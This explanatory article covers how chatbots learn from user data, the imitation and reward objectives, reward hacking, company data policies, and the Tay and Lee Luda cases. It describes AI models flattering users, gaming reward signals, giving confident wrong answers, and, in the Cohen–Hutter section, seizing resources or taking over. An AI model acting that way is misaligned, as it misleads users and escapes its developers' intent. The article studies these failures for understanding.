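# Objectives for chatbots that learn from their users

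## How a chatbot learns from its users, and what it can be trained to aim for

A chatbot is a program that holds conversations in ordinary language. The large chatbots of 2026 run on language models, which use a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to calculate how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far. Developers train a model by giving it text to predict or by scoring its responses, and after each attempt they adjust the weights slightly so that the next attempt scores better. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists three sources of material for the models behind ChatGPT: the public internet, partners who supply data, and the company's own users, trainers and researchers.

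Unlike the other sources, users react to the chatbot. They supply words that a model can copy, but they also rate answers, stay or leave, and keep or discard the work the chatbot does for them. A developer who wants to use these signals has to choose which of them count as success. That choice sets the training objective, the quantity that training pushes the model to increase, and a poor choice can make a chatbot behave badly in public. In 2016, Microsoft's Tay copied whatever users said to it, and in April 2025, a ChatGPT update that rewarded answers users rated well made the chatbot flatter them.

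### From one message to a changed model

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to put all their savings into a friend's company, then presses the thumbs-up button on the reply. The chatbot's developer records the rating in a log, but the model does not change at that moment. The *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists what Google collects from such an exchange with its chatbot, Gemini: the user's prompt and any files, the response, the steps the model took to produce it, the feedback, and technical records of how the app behaved.

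Next the company filters the log. It drops conversations from users who have refused permission and from account types it has promised not to use, which usually include business accounts. It also tries to remove identifying information. Anthropic reports in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that automated tools filter or obscure sensitive data before the company uses conversations with its chatbot Claude. Google cuts the link between a chat and its account before sending the chat to outside reviewers. Meta also removes duplicates and low-quality material.

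Someone has to decide what a chatbot should learn from a recorded conversation. One option is to turn the conversation into a training example. Google's reviewers judge whether responses were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. A suggested response, paired with the original question, can then be used in supervised fine-tuning, which further trains an existing model to reproduce example responses.

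The other option is to turn the record into a reward signal, a number attached to a response. The thumbs-up is explicit feedback, a judgement the user gave on purpose. If the user had rephrased the question, the developer could have read that as implicit feedback, a judgement inferred from behaviour, and given the response a lower number. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) classifies users' follow-up messages as negative feedback when they rephrase a request, point out a mistake or ask for something the answer left out.

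*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI trains ChatGPT. Engineers start with a model that has already learned to predict general text and fine-tune it on ideal responses written by people or by existing models. They then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes responses to prompts, reward signals rate them, and training adjusts the weights to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Several signals, each with its own weighting, cover whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the Model Spec (OpenAI's written standard for how its models should behave), and whether users like it. One person's thumbs-up is a very small part of the signal for whether users like a response.

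Before release, OpenAI tests the candidate model with standard questions, conversations with in-house experts, and safety checks that can block a launch. It then runs an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their ratings, preferences and usage with those of users on the old one. User reactions can therefore serve both as a reward in training and as evidence in the A/B test. If users reliably give high ratings to a certain kind of bad answer, the A/B test will not expose the error that training on those ratings introduced.

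OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in roughly the year after the model's launch in May 2024. At that pace, a user who gave a response a thumbs-up might wait months for a model that the rating had helped to change, and everyone else would get the same model.

### Four routes from user input to behaviour

A chatbot learns from a user most quickly within the current conversation, while retraining is slower. The model receives the whole exchange so far each time it writes a reply, so anything the user says can change the next answer without changing the model's weights. For example, xAI (2025), the company behind the chatbot Grok, invites users to ask for replies in the style of a wizard or an amateur stand-up comic. The effect lasts only until the chat ends and doesn't carry over to other users.

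Stored memory carries the effect into later chats by saving facts or preferences as text and adding them to the model's input when the same user returns. Google lets users with this feature view, edit and delete the summary that Gemini keeps about them. Memory can make a chatbot agree with one person more and more over many months without any change to the model. A user who has refused to let their chats be used for training may still have memory switched on, because OpenAI, for example, has separate settings for training and memory.

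Periodic retraining, the path that the savings question took above, changes the model's weights and therefore its behaviour for all users. It is also the hardest route to reverse. A user can delete a memory in seconds, but Anthropic tells users who withdraw permission for training that their data will stay in models it has already trained and in training runs already under way (*How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*).

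Some companies also make updates within hours. The maker of the code editor Cursor can collect reactions to today's model, train on them and release the result the same day. A company can also rewrite the system prompt, the instructions that the model reads before every conversation, without changing the weights. OpenAI did this in April 2025 as a stopgap while it spent about a day restoring an older model. Fast updates help with repairs, but they leave less time for filtering and testing. This gives a group of trolls, users who deliberately feed a system abuse or false ratings, a better chance of affecting the public version before anyone notices.

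### Two objectives in mathematical form

Most training on user data follows one of two formulas. The imitation objective scores a model by how closely its output matches what people said in the same situation:

$$J_{\text{imitation}}(\theta)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta\,(y_t \mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the context (the conversation so far), and $y$ is the reply a person actually gave, split into $T$ words or pieces of words. The piece at position $t$ is $y_t$, and $y_{<t}$ is all the pieces before it. The model's weights are $\theta$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to the next piece. Training adjusts $\theta$ to raise the total score over all the examples. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so a perfect score is zero, which the model would reach only by assigning probability 1 to every piece of the reply.

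OpenAI illustrates prediction with the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___", which a writer might finish with "right", "around" or "back". If six writers in ten chose "right", three "around" and one "back", the model gets the highest average score by giving those words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The objective rewards matching these proportions and has no term for whether the words are true or kind. If a tenth of the replies in the training data are abusive, the best-scoring model is abusive a tenth of the time. The same objective can therefore produce a decent assistant from carefully written examples and a foul-mouthed one from raw public chat.

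The reward objective has no human reply to copy. The model writes its own responses and training raises their expected reward, less a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as:

$$J_{\text{reward}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\;y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\,r(x,y)-\beta\,\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over contexts $x$ from a collection of prompts $\mathcal{D}$ and over responses $y$ that the current model writes to them. The reward for response $y$ in context $x$ is $r(x,y)$. The starting model is $p_0$, and the logarithm compares how likely the response is now with how likely it was at the start. Averaged over the model's responses, this comparison is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the model hasn't changed and grows as it moves further from $p_0$. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily the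 objective penalizes this divergence, so a higher $\beta$ keeps the model closer to $p_0$, even when changing more would increase the reward.

For some tasks a program can compute $r$, for instance by running the model's code. Developers can't score advice about savings this way, so they often train a reward model, a second model that predicts which responses people prefer or how users will react. In the textbook version, people compare pairs of responses, and the developer fits the reward model so that the probability of a person preferring response $a$ to response $b$ is $1/(1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)})$. Equal scores mean even odds, and a two-point lead means that about 88% of people should prefer the higher-scoring response. The reward model can then score millions of responses that no person has read, but its scores will also reflect any weaknesses in the raters' judgment.

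### Five measures of success

Neither formula settles what a chatbot should aim for. The imitation objective leaves open whose words to copy, and the reward objective leaves $r$ blank. Developers have five main candidates for filling the gap:

- Matching what people say. A good reply is the one a person would probably have given.
- Winning approval. A good reply earns a thumbs-up, or wins when users see two answers side by side.
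- Keeping people engaged. Engagement is how often and how much people use a product, whatever good it does them, so a good reply is one that keeps the user writing or brings them back tomorrow.
- Completing the user's task. A good reply gets done what the user came for, and the user keeps the result.
- Serving the user's considered interests, or meeting a written standard. A good reply is one the user would endorse after reflection and with the facts in hand, or one that complies with rules the developer has set down in advance.

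A chatbot could give the person with the savings, described earlier, one of three replies. A cheering reply would be: "Do it! You believe in your friend, and that counts for more than any spreadsheet." A questioning reply would not give an answer yet: "What a big moment! How did you two meet? Tell me everything and we'll work through it together." A cautious reply would be: "I wouldn't put in all of it. New companies often fail, and you may be unable to sell your share when you need the money. Decide how much you could afford to lose, and ask to see the accounts first." The scores below, out of ten, are invented but plausible.

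| Measure | Cheering | Questioning | Cautious | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching what people say (messages between friends) | 6 | 5 | 2 | cheering, questioning, cautious |
| Winning approval | 8 | 3 | 5 | cheering, cautious, questioning |
| Keeping people engaged | 2 | 9 | 4 | questioning, cautious, cheering |
| Completing the task | 6 | 1 | 8 | cautious, cheering, questioning |
| Considered interests or written standard | 1 | 5 | 9 | cautious, questioning, cheering |

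The replies rank in a different order in each row. Friends texting each other tend to encourage or ask for the story, and they seldom write a paragraph on selling shares. Someone who has half decided to invest will probably like being told yes and will be irritated by a reply that dodges the question, even though that reply keeps the conversation going. The cheering reply does better than it deserves on the task measure because it answers the user's question. It ranks last on the final measure, which accounts for what may happen to the money.

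The numbers would change under different assumptions. If the chatbot imitated members of a personal finance forum, the cautious reply might come first for imitation too, and some users give their highest ratings to blunt advice. The last row is the most open to dispute, because somebody has to decide what a person's considered interests are. Perhaps the savings are small, or the user knows the business well and would invest after any amount of reflection. A written standard makes this judgement explicit, so that outsiders can argue with it, but the judgement is still largely the developer's. OpenAI was already working this way early in the life of ChatGPT. Its *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) describes human reviewers who rated possible outputs against the company's guidelines. It also acknowledges that companies should not settle such rules alone, and warns that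 customisation without limits could produce "sycophantic AIs that mindlessly amplify people's existing beliefs". Sycophancy here means telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests, as the cheering reply does on a small scale.

### Why every signal is a proxy

The developer would most like to know whether the user who asked the savings question ended up better off. The friend's company may take three years to fail, and by then the user has no reason to report back. Even a prompt report would not show what would have happened after a different answer. So the developer uses a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the outcome it wants. A thumbs-up stands in for help, another message for interest, and the absence of a follow-up question for a finished task, although the user may have given up. If the developer uses a written standard instead, a person or another model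 must judge each response against it, and that verdict is also a proxy. OpenAI likewise calls its pre-release tests a proxy for how useful a model is.

Users' praise can be a poor guide to the quality of a chatbot's responses. Liu and colleagues took samples of 1,000 user messages from each of two large collections of chatbot logs, and compared the requests that led to praise with requests drawn at random. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic in both collections. On reading them, the researchers found that users tended to praise the model for going along with improper requests, and that in one collection many were trying to talk it out of its safety rules. A developer who rewarded the model for all the praise in those logs would, in part, be training it to misbehave. The difference in toxicity was small, so this is a reason to inspect praise before using it, but hardly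 a reason to discard it all.

A measure that only loosely tracks what designers want does limited damage when people only monitor it. It can do more when a model is trained on it, because training reinforces whatever behavior raises the score. Reward hacking is earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. For example, a model rewarded for longer conversations can end every reply with a question, and a model rewarded for thumbs-up can agree with everybody.

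The reward formula shows how strong this pull can be. In the model that maximises it, the probability of each response is its starting probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model gives the cautious reply 50% of the time, the questioning reply 30% and the cheering reply 20%, and the reward is the approval scores from the table. With $\beta=5$, the cautious reply is still the most likely at 47%, but the cheering reply rises to 34%. With $\beta=1$, the cheering reply rises to 88%. If the reward is instead the scores for considered interests, still with $\beta=1$, the cautious reply rises to almost 99%. The drift penalty can slow the move towards a bad target, but it works the same way when the target is good.

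Combining several signals gives some protection, because a trick that raises one may lower another. This works only while each signal has enough weight to affect training. OpenAI also admits that each of its own signals "has its quirks".

### Which companies train on consumer chats in 2026

Large American companies normally train their chatbots on consumer conversations. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* reviewed 28 policy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and found that all six train their models on users' input, though only some let users opt out. In September 2026, *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reported that most major chatbots still train on users' input by default, so consent often means only that the user has not objected.

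ChatGPT follows that pattern. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* states that sharing conversations for training is on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts, and that users can turn it off with the "Improve the model for everyone" setting. OpenAI does not train on temporary chats or, by default, on data from business accounts. If a user who has opted out rates a response with a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation.

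When Gemini's Keep activity setting is on, Google may use chats to train its models. Human reviewers read some of these chats, and Google keeps the reviewed ones for up to three years. In March 2025, the equivalent setting was on by default for adults. When Keep activity is off, Google keeps new chats for 72 hours and does not train on them unless the user sends feedback, which can include the last 24 hours of conversation. Audio recordings and live video need a separate permission, which is off by default.

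Until 2025, Anthropic trained on Claude conversations only if users had switched the option on, as Wheeler (2025) records in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. The new terms allow training unless users switch it off. Anthropic presents this as a choice, and it required existing users to choose by 8 October 2025 to keep using Claude. It keeps users' data for five years if they allow training and for 30 days if they refuse. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* repeated that users control whether their conversations improve its models, but *Is my data used for model training?* lists exceptions. Anthropic may use conversations flagged for safety review, and it stores the whole conversation behind any thumbs rating for up to five years, removing the link to the user's ID before using the feedback.

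Microsoft lets Copilot users opt out of training on their text and voice chats separately, and both choices apply only to future conversations. Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* says the company hopes, for example, to improve answers using pooled thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and to learn colloquial phrases and local references from the chats themselves. xAI also lets Grok users opt out, but it may still train on their feedback. In some regions outside the EU and the UK, people who use Grok without logging in cannot opt out at all. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, part of a Stanford index of AI developers' transparency, found that xAI gives some information about how usage data enters training but does not answer the question directly.

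Meta adds people's interactions with its AI features to its training data on a rolling basis. In *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), Meta extended this practice to the EU, along with training on adults' public posts and comments, and told people there they could object to the use of their public data.

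## Tay, 2016: copying whatever users said

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that wrote like a young American on social media. Its developers expected it to learn conversation from the people it talked to. About 16 hours later, Microsoft took it offline because it was posting racist, sexist and antisemitic messages. Tay became the standard example of users corrupting a chatbot. There is little evidence that users taught it much, but the objective Microsoft described, copying its users, would have caused similar problems even in a system that learned perfectly.

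### What Microsoft released and promised

Microsoft's research division and Bing search team aimed Tay at Americans aged 18 to 24 and put it on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. The name stood for "thinking about you", according to Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025), a University of Texas case study, and the design apparently drew on XiaoIce, a chatbot Microsoft already ran in China. Vanian (2016) reported on launch day, in *Microsoft Unveils Sarcastic Millennial Chat Bot Powered By Artificial Intelligence*, that the company had disclosed little about the technology. Microsoft had mined anonymised public data and added material from a staff that included improvisational comedians.

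Tay's website, as quoted by a commenter on Product Hunt, said "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" and promised a more personal experience. CIO's *Meet Tay, Microsoft's new AI chat bot* listed what Tay could store about a user: nickname, gender, favourite food, ZIP code and relationship status. A stored profile affects only the person it describes, so for Tay to get smarter for everybody, one user's words had to change the replies that other users received. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, Tay would start from the public data and the comedians' lines, find patterns in its conversations, and reproduce them in later ones. Microsoft published no formula, but the plan amounts to an objective of imitating the public.

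### The first 16 hours

Tay's early exchanges were mostly banter and weak jokes. On his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016), Russell Thomas reconstructed what came next from tweets and from posts on /pol/, a 4chan message board whose members enjoy provoking people. A thread about Tay opened there at 11:00. For almost six hours members sent the bot abuse more or less at random, and Thomas found little effect. At about 16:50 a Twitter user discovered by accident that Tay would repeat whatever followed the words "repeat after me", and five minutes later someone posted instructions on /pol/. Kantrowitz reported in *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* that members of 8chan, a similar site, also joined in.

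The Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016) lists some of the results, including Holocaust denial, support for genocide and a sexist insult to a game developer. *TayAndYou*, by the machine-learning blogger Smerity, puts Tay's output at over 96,000 tweets in a day, or about 100 a minute over 16 hours.

Microsoft's explanation shifted over the next two days. The company first described the posts as a by-product of learning: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" (Ingram, 2016, *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*). A spokesperson then blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills" (WBOI, 2016). On 25 March Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, published an apology. He wrote that a group of people had exploited a vulnerability in a coordinated attack, and that Microsoft took full responsibility for not foreseeing this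 possibility. The company had filtered Tay, stress-tested it and studied it with varied groups of users, but had overlooked this particular attack. Tay would return only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent.

Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online five days later during a test. It posted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, then got stuck sending its followers the message "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second. Microsoft took it down again and released a different chatbot, Zo, in December.

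### How much did users teach it?

The "repeat after me" function is the best-documented cause, and it involved no learning. A user supplied a sentence, Tay posted it, and the user took a screenshot that made the sentence look like Tay's own. Thomas at first wrote that the repeated text also entered Tay's language system and resurfaced in later conversations, but he withdrew the claim after searching for examples and finding none.

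Nobody outside Microsoft knows where the function came from. In a follow-up post, Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas argued that it was a hand-written rule left over from ALICE, an open-source chatbot. A set of ALICE rules from 2001 contains entries for "repeat after me" and "repeat this". But when Thomas tried a public version of ALICE, "repeat after me" produced only three dots, while "repeat this" made the program echo him. A leftover rule is plausible because older chatbots had rules of this kind, but this isn't evidence enough to conclude that Tay used ALICE.

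Tay also composed offensive replies that no user had dictated. When a reporter for MIT Technology Review teased it for failing to choose between two pop singers, it replied with a crude remark about rape. Another user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay's answer linked him to Hitler, totalitarianism and the invention of atheism. Thomas read this as an ordinary text-generation error, because the same sentence pattern, filled with Jesus and Christianity, would have passed as a sensible reply about a Christian. When a user asked about the Holocaust, Tay answered that it was made up. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* explains that a chatbot can produce such a reply just by recognising a noun and drawing associations from earlier text, without understanding the event.

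These replies may not have come from that day's users. Smerity argues that Tay was toxic before its release because Microsoft had trained it on unfiltered tweets. One of its wittier answers duplicated a tweet from a month earlier, and Smerity expected most of the other replies that drew attention to be near-exact repeats of old material too. He thinks it entirely possible that Tay learned nothing after launch. An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog, who claimed to have worked on Tay early in its development, called it a search engine. That description would fit the duplicated tweet, but the comment is weak evidence by itself.

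The opposing account appears in PromptRiskDB, which reproduces an entry from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. According to this entry, trolls used "repeat after me" to skew Tay's dataset towards abuse, and Tay then repeated the abuse, unprompted, to innocent users. MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) takes a position in between. According to the article, Microsoft did design Tay to work users' text into its replies and tweets, but "learning" is probably not the right word for recording, slicing and reassembling strings of words.

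Users may have taught Tay something in 16 hours, but nobody has shown that they did. Proof would require a phrase that trolls fed to Tay, that Tay later said to someone else, and that was not in its original data. Only someone with Microsoft's logs could check for such a phrase. The repeat function most likely accounts for much of the worst material, and the original data for a good part of the rest.

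Reports also disagree about Tay's filters. WBOI reported that Tay apparently lacked the list of forbidden words that chatbots usually have. Thomas found that it did have a fixed response to Gamergate, an online harassment campaign in the video-game world. So Microsoft had blocked at least some subjects it expected to cause trouble, but it had not blocked "Hitler".

### What a perfect copier would do

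*Tay and the Dangers of Artificial Stupidity* (Bailey, 2016) suggests judging Tay by its objective function alone, without regard to what its tweets mean. If Tay had worked as advertised, it would have learned quickly and accurately from everyone who wrote to it. Asked by a woman whether she should work in technology, it would have given the answer people most commonly give. If every response in its data came from a sexist, a sexist answer would be correct by that function. Bailey gives Tay a fairly positive assessment by this standard, because its tweets were grammatical, sounded like a young person's and seemed to follow the conversation.

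The imitation objective counts messages, and the people who send the most messages are not typical. Take 1,000 users, of whom 1% are trolls. The ten trolls send 40 messages each, which makes 400. The other 990 people send two each, which makes 1,980. The trolls therefore supply 400 of 2,380 messages, or about 17%. In general, if a fraction $f$ of users are trolls and each sends $k$ times as many messages as an ordinary user, their share is

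$$s=\frac{fk}{fk+(1-f)}$$

Here $f$ is 0.01 and $k$ is 20. A copier that reproduced this mix in 96,000 tweets would post about 16,000 troll-like ones. If 5% of users were trolls, they would send just over half of all messages.

The average also understates the problem, because the objective scores each reply in its context and trolls return to a few subjects. Suppose half of their 400 messages are about genocide, but only 20 of the ordinary users' 1,980 are. Trolls then wrote 200 of the 220 messages on that subject, or 91%. A copier that reproduces the mix would answer nine in ten questions about genocide as a troll would. One that always gives the most common reply, as in Bailey's description, would do so every time. On most other subjects it would never copy the trolls, so a developer who tested it with small talk would find nothing wrong.

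Replying in kind makes matters worse. People often answer an insult with an insult, so a faithful copier does too, and an ordinary user who receives abuse from the bot may send some back. The copier then learns from that reply. Let $q$ be the chance that an ordinary user answers abuse with abuse, and assume that ordinary users are abusive only in retaliation and that trolls always are. The abusive share of all messages, $a$, settles where

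$$a=s+(1-s)\,q\,a,\qquad\text{so}\qquad a=\frac{s}{1-(1-s)\,q}$$

With $s$ at 17% and $q$ at 30%, the abusive share rises to 22%. Trolls will probably also send more messages, since a bot that swears back is more fun to provoke. If each troll doubles their output to 80 messages, $s$ rises to 29% and the abusive share to 37%. These figures are invented, but Kantrowitz describes the trolling of Tay as snowballing once people saw that they could make the bot say almost anything.

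### Whose words to copy

One fix MIT Technology Review lists is to stop the system learning from a single user. A developer could partly do this by capping how many messages each person contributes, or by giving every person the same total weight. The table shows the trolls' share of the training material under each rule, still with 40 messages from each troll and two from everybody else.

| Rule | 1% of users are trolls | 10% of users are trolls |
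|---|---|---|
| Count every message | 17% | 69% |
| Count at most five messages per user | 2.5% | 22% |
| Give every user equal weight | 1% | 10% |

A cap works well against a few obsessive people, but less well against one person with many accounts or a message board that sends hundreds of new users at once, which is closer to what happened to Tay.

None of these rules is neutral. Counting every message gives the most influence to whoever types most. Weighting every user equally treats a troll and a patient teacher as equally good examples. A developer can leave trolls out, as Meta later tried to do with automatic screening for its chatbot BlenderBot 3, but then has to decide who counts as a troll. A teenager typing slurs to see what happens clearly does, but someone who sincerely holds a hateful view and expresses it politely is a harder case, because they are taking part in good faith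 and a faithful sample of the public would include them.

Microsoft had already chosen whom Tay should sound like when it hired comedians and picked an age group to mimic. It chose these people because they were funny or because they were its market. When it released Tay on Twitter, it let anyone who talked to the bot make part of that choice.

### When the copy is imperfect

Choosing good people to copy would deal with the trolls. It might also seem to guarantee that the system never does anything those people would not do. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, examines this idea in *Against mimicry*, on Arbital. He grants that a "copycat", which predicts what its user would do and does it, will not plan to take over the world unless the user would have done so in its place. He also doesn't think it matters much that people are bad at some tasks, because the system could imitate a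 person who already has help from a simpler AI.

His objection is that machines and people have different abilities, so a machine usually can't match a person exactly. It then has to choose among the things it can do, and the closest match may be a bad one. For example, a person might show a robot how to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about three seconds, and the pile collapses in the other 5%. The robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs ten seconds. It can also knock the pile over in a way that looks almost exactly like the person's failures.

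Under many natural definitions of imitation, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time. A robot that always fails matches the person's behaviour in 5% of trials, while one that always stacks slowly never matches, because the person never stacks slowly. The imitation formula gives the same ranking. The robot cannot earn credit for the fast successes, so it can only improve its score through the probability it gives to collapsed piles. Moving any probability from failing to slow stacking lowers the score, even though the person wants the robot to stack slowly.

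A chatbot can go wrong in a similar way if it learns from the answers of a doctor who knows nearly everything patients ask and so hardly ever writes "I'm not sure". When the chatbot lacks an answer, a confident, specific and wrong reply resembles the doctor's writing more closely than an honest "I'm not sure" does. Better examples from the same doctor would not fix this, because the doctor can answer questions that the chatbot can't.

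Christiano concludes that imitation does not guarantee that the system "won't do anything I wouldn't do", and that nobody should want such a guarantee, since it would rule out stacking slowly. He considers it sensible to fall back on maximising a score, based either on the outcome the person seems to want or on a rater's opinion of how well the system has reproduced the intended behaviour. But he recognises that maximisation has its own problems, and thinks it is worth some effort to repair direct imitation instead.

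### Is imitation safer for advanced systems?

Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025) that an advanced system trained to imitate people would very likely not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, they reason, and very few people would accept everyone's death if they had such control. A system that took control and accepted everyone's death would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a human, and an advanced imitator will probably be a good one. They contrast imitators with reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which are trained to be as competent as possible and have nothing in their objective that requires them to stay humanlike.

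Most of the paper answers six objections. In one, David Krueger argues that "achieve this goal as well as possible" is a simpler rule than "achieve this goal as a person would", so a learner might adopt it and seize every resource within reach. Cohen and Hutter reply that no human has ever pursued a goal by taking over the world first, so the training data would contradict the simpler rule. Their premise about what people would do with total control is weaker. Nobody has had such control, so there is no behaviour to copy, and some people might well use it to subjugate the rest.

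Cohen and Hutter, working with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, have themselves shown why unfamiliar situations are dangerous. Their 2024 paper, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, studies what happens when developers train an imitator further with rewards and rely on the drift penalty, the $\beta$ term in the reward formula, to keep it close to human behaviour. In a new situation, the imitator has not seen enough to rule out actions that the person would never take, so it gives those actions a small probability.

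Suppose the person would never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. Suppose also that the action earns five points more reward than any other and that $\beta$ is 1. Reward training multiplies the action's relative probability by $e^5$, or about 148, so after rescaling the model takes it 60% of the time. If the imitator had assigned the action its true probability of zero, multiplying by any reward factor would have left it at zero.

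More data helps less than one would hope. For any hypothesis that fits everything the person has done so far, another makes the same predictions until some new event first occurs, then predicts the pursuit of reward. Past behaviour cannot separate the two, so an ideal statistical learner can prefer the first only because it is simpler. If the second takes ten more bits to write down, it keeps about a thousandth of the first one's weight until the event occurs, however long the record grows. The simplest events that have not yet happened do become more complicated as the record grows, but extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues also tested the idea on a real language model, Mixtral, and found that it did not readily rule out simple behaviours and that reward training exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. As a remedy, they propose an imitator that asks for help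 when it is uncertain, but an exact version would take too much computation to run, and they had no way to test the proposal in practice.

Christiano and Cohen disagree less than they seem to. Christiano denies that an imperfect copier comes with a guarantee, and gives the example of a dropped pile of blocks. Cohen and Hutter claim that one outcome, extinction, is unlikely for a very good copier. Both claims can be true, and the work on reward training supports Christiano's because it shows that staying close to an imitation of a person is different from staying close to the person.

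Christiano expects that even machines that are superhuman in many respects will fall short of people in others, so they won't be able to mimic a person exactly in any rich domain. Cohen and Hutter, by contrast, rely on advanced imitators being hard to tell from humans. They also disagree with Christiano about a separate argument he made in 2016. He suggested that a powerful predictor might give serious weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are generating its data and will insert a well-timed false prediction to serve their own ends. Cohen and Hutter answer that a hypothesis without the beings explains the same data more simply, so the predictor should favor it. They report that Christiano considers his argument only possibly correct for the systems people will actually build.

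Nothing proposed in this dispute would have prevented Tay's offensive posts. Some people insult strangers and deny the Holocaust, so a chatbot that copied people perfectly would do both.

### Did Microsoft owe the public more care?

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) argue in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* that developers of "learning software" should expect surprises, and that "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse" when one occurs. They use the term for any program that changes itself in response to its interactions. The code of ordinary software is fixed at release, so its developers can test what they will ship and trace an error to its cause. Learning software keeps changing after release, and its developers may not understand how a given behaviour arose.

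The paper sets out four duties. Developers should control the environment in which the software first learns, preferably with volunteers. Governments should strengthen the law, with something like the review boards that approve university research on people. Developers should be open about what they don't know about the system. They should also test and filter it more than they would other software, and wait longer before it affects the public. Miller and colleagues point to a better design in Candid, a social media app that learned to classify users' posts but published nothing it had generated itself.

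They are especially critical of the monitoring. They call human monitoring in the first 24 hours a minimum professional standard, and say it would have kept every offensive tweet from the public and left the attackers unsure whether they had succeeded. Even at 100 tweets a minute, about 17 people working at once could have read everything if each spent ten seconds on a tweet. Replies would have been a little slower, and a company of Microsoft's size could have paid for the reviewers. Smerity, however, takes the volume to mean that there was little or no oversight.

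Even so, Tay may be a poor example of their thesis. If the worst posts came from a leftover "repeat after me" rule and unfiltered old tweets, then Microsoft failed at ordinary quality control, as Thomas maintains, and the unpredictability of learning software contributed little. The extra duty would still apply to the product Microsoft advertised, which was supposed to change with every conversation.

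Microsoft had some reason to think that it knew how to do this safely. Since 2014 it had run the chatbot XiaoIce in China, measuring its success by how long people kept talking. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* recounts that Lee cited XiaoIce in his apology. XiaoIce had served some 40 million people without a comparable failure, and Kantrowitz adds that a similar bot in Japan had caused no such trouble.

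XiaoIce's record shows that a chatbot with a very large public can avoid disaster. It is weaker evidence about learning, because it bears on Tay's objective only if XiaoIce also copied its users. The two bots also dealt with different kinds of users. The New York Times report that Santa Clara University quotes describes people confiding in XiaoIce about broken hearts and lost jobs. Tay answered strangers in public on Twitter, where anyone who got it to say something vile had an audience.

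## Lee Luda, 2020 to 2021: copying private messages

On 23 December 2020, the Seoul startup Scatter Lab released Lee Luda on Facebook Messenger. The chatbot, also spelled Iruda in English, had the persona of a 20-year-old female student. Yonhap's *Chatbot Luda controversy leave questions over AI ethics, data collection* (2021) reports that it attracted more than 750,000 users and went offline after 20 days, following complaints about its remarks on minorities. Microsoft had invited the public to teach Tay, but Scatter Lab built Luda from private messages, mostly between young couples who did not know that a chatbot would repeat them.

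### Messages submitted for relationship advice

Scatter Lab ran two apps, Science of Love and Text At, that analysed people's feelings from their messages. Users of Science of Love submitted conversations from KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging app, and received advice and an estimate of how much affection the two people had for each other. The app had 2.3 million downloads in Korea, according to Kim's *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data*. Scatter Lab had advertised the 10 billion conversations it had collected as fuel for its AI technology, but most of the people who submitted them were unaware of this.

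South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, later found that Scatter Lab had trained Luda's model on about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 app users, or more than 15,000 per user (Future of Privacy Forum, *South Korea*). The company also put 100 million messages from women in their twenties into a response database, and programmed Luda to reply by picking one of them. Every conversation had at least one other participant, so the company probably held the words of far more than 600,000 people.

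### Selecting a reply instead of writing one

Luda therefore did not compose its sentences, as the large chatbots of 2026 do. A typical selecting chatbot gives each stored sentence a score for how well it fits the conversation, and sends the one that scores highest:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_{c\,\in\,\mathcal{C}}\; s_\theta(x,c)$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $\mathcal{C}$ is the response database, $c$ is one sentence in it, $s_\theta$ is the score from a model with weights $\theta$, and $\hat y$ is the reply. Developers can train such a model on real exchanges so that the reply a person gave scores higher than other sentences. This is still imitation, although the model learns only when to use a sentence that someone else wrote.

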